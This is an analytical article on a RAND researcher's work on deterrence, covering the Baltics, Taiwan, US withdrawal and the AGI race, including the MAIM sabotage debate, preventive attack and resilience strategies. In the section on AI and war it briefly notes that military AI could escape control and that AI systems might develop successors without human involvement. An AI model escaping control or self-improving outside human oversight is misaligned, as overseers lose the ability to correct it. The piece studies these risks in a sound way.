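Mueller sees advantages in punitive resistance. An attacker can persuade itself that sanctions will fade, or that an alliance will split before it launches a counteroffensive, but it cannot so easily dismiss losses that begin on the first day. The threat is also believable, because the defender carries it out by resisting, and armies usually fight when someone invades. This largely avoids a problem that Mueller saw in his earlier work, where he preferred denial to punishment partly because punitive threats often look like bluffs. The weakness of punitive resistance is that a defender who expects to lose anyway may save lives by surrendering early, and the attacker may count on that.

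In the 2018 article Mueller sets out the case for placing more NATO armoured forces in the Baltic states. Even if they could not win, they would slow the Russian invaders and force them to bunch together, which would make them easier to bomb. Russia would also have to kill many soldiers from the larger NATO countries to succeed, and those countries would then be unlikely to accept the conquest. By then NATO and the United States had sent the equivalent of two mechanized brigades to eastern Europe, and Mueller was unsure this was enough to change Russian expectations.

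Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much it makes sense to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster. Mueller points out that a Russian victory could be a catastrophe for NATO but that a Russian defeat could be far worse, because leaders facing humiliation might use nuclear weapons. He therefore favours at least a limited investment in prevention. He also warns against preparing for every imaginable threat but offers no threshold for deciding which ones are too unlikely to matter, so his case rests on judgement.

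His advice on China is mostly about Taiwan. In the later chapter, he urges Taiwan to make itself painful to invade and criticizes it for continuing to buy weapons that would not survive long in a war with China. *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific* (2022), a RAND study that Mueller wrote with thirteen others, recommends that the United States help Taiwan through many small activities, which could strengthen the island's defences over time with less danger of an extreme Chinese response.

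### Joint studies of Ukraine and American withdrawal

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Mueller joined Bryan Frederick, Samuel Charap and four other RAND researchers in studying how the war might spread to NATO. In July, Frederick, Charap and colleagues warned that Western sanctions and military aid might already have begun an escalation spiral, even though Moscow had not yet made a substantial direct response. In *Responding to a Limited Russian Attack on NATO During the Ukraine War* (2022), Frederick, Charap and Mueller then considered how Washington should react to attacks ranging from a single strike on an isolated military site to a barrage against many military and civilian targets. They thought the war had made a limited attack plausible, though NATO had long prepared mainly for a large one.

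Two other projects, both led by Miranda Priebe, concerned "restraint", the view that the United States should reduce its military role in Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. In *The Limits of Restraint* (2022), Priebe, Kristen Gunness, Mueller and Zachary Burdette worked out what restraint would mean for American forces in the Asia-Pacific. They proposed scenarios involving the defence of Japan as a basis for military planning under restraint.

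Supporters of restraint expect allies to do more for themselves when American troops leave, while opponents fear that allies will side with powerful neighbours or seek nuclear weapons. A team of eleven, with Mueller listed last, tested these expectations against partial American withdrawals from West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s. The allies tended to raise defence spending, cooperate more with their neighbours and stay aligned with Washington, according to a RAND newsletter.

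*Balancing Act* (Priebe, Pollmann and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the research, describes exceptions. West Germany cut its defence budget during an economic slowdown, partly because it did not expect the Americans to leave altogether. South Korea nearly doubled its defence spending between 1969 and 1974, but it also began a nuclear weapons programme, which it gave up only under intense American pressure.

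## The AI race and preventive attack, 2025 and 2026

Mueller's publications on AI are part of a RAND research programme on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which began as an initiative within RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and later became a separate centre. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which launched the group's newsletter, treats the timing of AGI as uncertain but accepts AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as technically credible. The acknowledgements in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* list Mueller among the centre's staff.

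RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts pay for the work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the collection that contains Mueller's main text on the subject, lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors. Several of them also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

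### The dispute over sabotage

The earliest of these publications is "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", a commentary that Mueller wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr in March 2025. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. They therefore expect its rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They want to turn these threats into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

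The RAND authors doubted that the threat was credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for acting. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

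They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage gives up roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed. In terms of Mueller's coercion calculus, giving in is no better than holding out, so the target may as well continue. Threatening to answer sabotage with sabotage has a similar weakness. Mueller cites the commentary's point that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in order to wreck the leader's.

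In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The commentary had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They agreed that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blamed the race rather than MAIM.

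They also concede that a determined state might keep racing, but argue that the threat would still force it to spend heavily on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, they add, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. They do name a threshold, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They think a somewhat vague threshold can still work, as with American warnings of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack.

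The disagreement is partly about how much damage sabotage has to do. Destroying a national AI industry might well require hundreds of strikes, but delaying one project might not, and Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most laboratories and fragile chip supply chains. Their answer on intelligence is weaker, because even if the race may create the uncertainty, a government that has prepared and promised to sabotage its rival has more ways to act on a mistake. They propose inspections and other transparency measures to reduce that danger and expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting them, but the threat could equally push rivals into hiding their work.

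### Would the race lead to war?

In July 2025 Mueller published "Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence". He lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI have said it could give a state:

- military and cyber power that other states cannot resist
- defences that protect it even from a large nuclear attack
- economic growth fast enough to change the balance of power
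- information tools that can manipulate a rival's political system

He treats all four as hypothetical. He uses the history of rising powers and of nuclear proliferation to ask when leaders might attack a rival's AI programme before it produced any of them. According to RAND's abstract, leaders who do not know what AGI will do may fear the worst, but they may also hesitate to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Mueller concludes that governments should take seriously the possibility of a dangerous period both before and after AGI appears.

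That month the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a calmer article by Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big ...". It describes how AI could make a state strong enough to be tempted into aggression, or frighten its rivals into preventive war. AI could also reduce the deaths and expense of war, or cause so much upheaval at home that leaders look for an enemy abroad. Military AI could malfunction or escape control, and AI advisers could give leaders wrong or belligerent advice. According to a RAND newsletter, Mueller and his co-authors think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide checks.

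The two texts differ mainly in emphasis. Mueller had made the same kind of argument about the Baltic states, where he thought a Russian invasion was unlikely but still worth some effort to prevent. Human oversight is the least reassuring of the checks because states may hand more decisions to AI as the race continues.

### What leaders believe

Mueller's fullest treatment of the subject is "Averting Attacks Against AGI Development", his chapter in the September 2025 collection. He reasons that the AI race can cause additional wars only if it gives leaders a new reason to consider force and deterrence then fails. He focuses on deterrence because other writers had concentrated on the reasons for aggression.

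Mueller defines AGI as AI that outperforms people and can also improve itself and create new applications autonomously. Enthusiasts' predictions of explosive growth and transformed armies depend on that autonomy. But he thinks the risk of attack depends less on what AGI can do, and when, than on what leaders believe about it.

In another chapter of the collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could realistically test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a government that fears an AI-enabled disarming strike is mistaken, but it may still attack to prevent one.

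Mueller thinks preventive attack is the most relevant way the race could lead to war. He uses the term more loosely than in *Striking First*, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and other hostile acts short of war. The target might be AI hardware, the power supply, the models themselves or the people who work on them. A state that expects to lose the race is the obvious attacker, but one that has already built AGI might attack to keep its lead. Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also consider this possibility in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

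He warns against assuming that China wants to attack. Its leaders might let American companies do the pioneering work, obtain the results through espionage and expect to apply them better. Damaging American laboratories would then be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### A worked example

Mueller's chapter contains no equations, but a simplified version of his earlier calculus shows how its three strategies differ. The formula and numbers here are an illustration and not his. Suppose that a state attacks a rival's AI programme if:

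pV − C > S

V is the value of a successful attack, and p is the chance of success. C is the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation, and S is the value of not attacking. In each row after the first, only the quantities named there change.

| Situation | Value of attacking | Value of not attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, p = 0.5, C = 20, S = 0 | 30 | 0 | attacks |
| Defences lower p to 0.1 | −10 | 0 | does not attack |
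| Threats raise C to 60 | −10 | 0 | does not attack |
| Reassurance raises S to 40 | 30 | 40 | does not attack |
| p = 0.1, but the attack is cheap (C = 2) | 8 | 0 | attacks |
| p = 0.1, but the state is desperate (S = −30) | −10 | −30 | attacks |

The last two rows show how good defences can fail to deter an attack. If the attacker would lose little by attacking, the defender would have to lower the chance of success below 2 percent. The desperate state would attack even with no chance of success, because it would lose 20 in a failed attack but 30 if it didn't attack.

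### Protect and preempt

The first strategy is a version of denial. A government can intercept attacks, hide likely targets, make them harder to damage, or spread work across many sites so that losing one does little harm. These measures work in advance and do not depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat.

Protective measures also place a heavy burden on the defender. A government that relies on threats bears most of the burden only if it has to carry them out, but one that relies on protection bears it from the start, partly through slower AI development. The more it values reaching AGI first, the less it will like that delay. An AI industry also has many weak points, and protecting most of them may achieve little if the attacker can strike one of the others. Mueller adds that denial works only if attacking requires some sacrifice. Conventional war almost always requires a large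 one, but some ways of attacking AI targets do not.

To "preempt," a more aggressive option, is to destroy the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Mueller includes this option because it also lowers the rival's chance of success. But between the United States and China, it could start the war that the strategy is supposed to avoid.

### Threaten and respond

A government that cannot protect everything may prefer to threaten punishment. Mueller thinks this could be cheaper, particularly for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. The punishment would have to go beyond damaging the attacker's own AI programme, because of the rook-for-queen problem. But a harsher response is riskier to carry out, so the attacker may not believe the threat.

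Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem for very large attacks, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. A nuclear response is not believable below some level of damage, and neither side knows exactly where that level is. A government can strengthen a smaller threat by committing itself publicly or by announcing which acts will bring retaliation, though such an announcement may also show the enemy how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike binding themselves this way, and Mueller notes that both American and Russian leaders have recently failed to carry out such threats.

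Retaliation also requires knowing who carried out the attack. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a covert attack might leave real doubt about who was responsible. In the example, retaliation that costs the attacker 40 raises C from 20 to 60 only if the attacker is sure it will happen. If the attacker puts the chance at one half, C rises only to 40, attacking is still worth 10, and the threat fails. To deter the attack, the attacker's estimate of that chance would have to exceed three in four. Mueller suggests this problem may be limited, because attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

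Attribution matters much less for MAIM because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone learns who did it. This also makes MAIM-style attacks hard for Mueller's second strategy to deter.

### Reassure and reward

The third strategy is to make peace more attractive. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Possible remedies include joint development by American and Chinese companies, or openness that calms fears about American intentions. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to be a moderating influence.

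A more surprising option is for the United States to deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that rivals could punish it for misusing AGI. Mueller thinks this would be difficult in practice because the infrastructure is large, much of it has backups, and private companies own most of it. Rivals would also have to believe they could do enough damage to matter. Nuclear powers are vulnerable to one another mainly because missile defence is physically difficult, and hardly by choice.

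He is cautious about reassurance in general. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government will find evidence for its suspicions. It will also pay more attention to American actions than to American statements, so racing hard makes reassurance more difficult. Rewards also have a credibility problem, because a state can withdraw them later. They work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. He thinks the approach is currently more promising with other countries than between the United States and China.

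### Combining the strategies

Any real policy would mix the three, but they can conflict. A country cannot protect its AI industry as fully as possible and also leave it vulnerable in order to reassure others. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but improve its ability to attack. Forces that can carry out a punitive threat may look like preparation for aggression, and sabotaging a rival's military AI may convince it that war is coming.

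Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others. Backup facilities and most forms of protection do little to help a country attack anyone. Better attribution makes retaliation more credible and threatens only states that plan to attack. These seem the chapter's strongest ideas, because they make sense whether China is desperate, opportunistic or content to follow.

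He ends with three recommendations:

- **Reduce obvious vulnerabilities.** The size and variety of the American AI industry already help. Companies may resist the cost of further protection, and the government should have specialists look for weaknesses as an attacker would, since the worst ones may not be obvious.
- **Avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for military power.** This advice is for the country in the lead, whose boasts may frighten its rivals. Mueller admits that the US government has less influence over these beliefs than companies that need to attract investors.
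- **Talk to China about shared risks and benefits.** He expects this to help only in a small way. He also finds it odd that people who predict breathtaking technological change assume that the two countries' hostility will stay the same.

Mueller's broader optimism is based on the historical record, in which states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, especially since 1945. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. The record is more relevant to open war than to covert sabotage, and Mueller himself expects limited attacks to be harder to prevent. He worries about them partly because a small attack can grow into a large war.

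### The forecast and AI progress by late 2026

In the chapter, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies, armies and governments would need more than a few years to integrate it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

AI has progressed very fast since then. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 this length was about an hour on METR's tasks, which were mostly software. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

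Mueller's definition also requires autonomous self-improvement, which AI had only partly achieved. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March ("Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", November 2026). Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", October 2026). But OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 ("Research acceleration", September 2026).

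AGI as Mueller defines it had therefore not arrived, and his forecast could still be right, but it looks much less likely to be than it did in 2025. His argument about beliefs would hold even if AGI arrived sooner than he forecast, but his practical advice would be less useful, because protecting facilities and building trust with China both take years.

### Riding out the transition

In January 2026, a team of seven that included Mueller and Burdette published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). The team examines how AI could affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offence and defence. It suggests that American forces use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, resilience against cyberattack and "mission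 command", which leaves junior commanders to decide how to carry out their orders.

Mazarr, Mueller's co-author on the MAIM commentary, has since proposed an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack rather than on a constant threat to strike first.

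In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller published *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, which also borrows from the Cold War. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it, and to do so without disrupting American progress. It also aims to leave leaders as many long-term options as possible.

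Mueller's chapter counts resilience among the measures that do little to undermine the other strategies, so it is a sensible foundation. Countering an adversary's new weapons is harder to do without alarming it, because an effective defence can look like preparation for a first strike. Resilience does little to calm a government that already sees losing the race as intolerable, so Mazarr's promises of restraint would have to help with that. Unlike plans that depend on knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it, the strategy would suffer little from a mistaken forecast, provided the United States builds the resilience in time.
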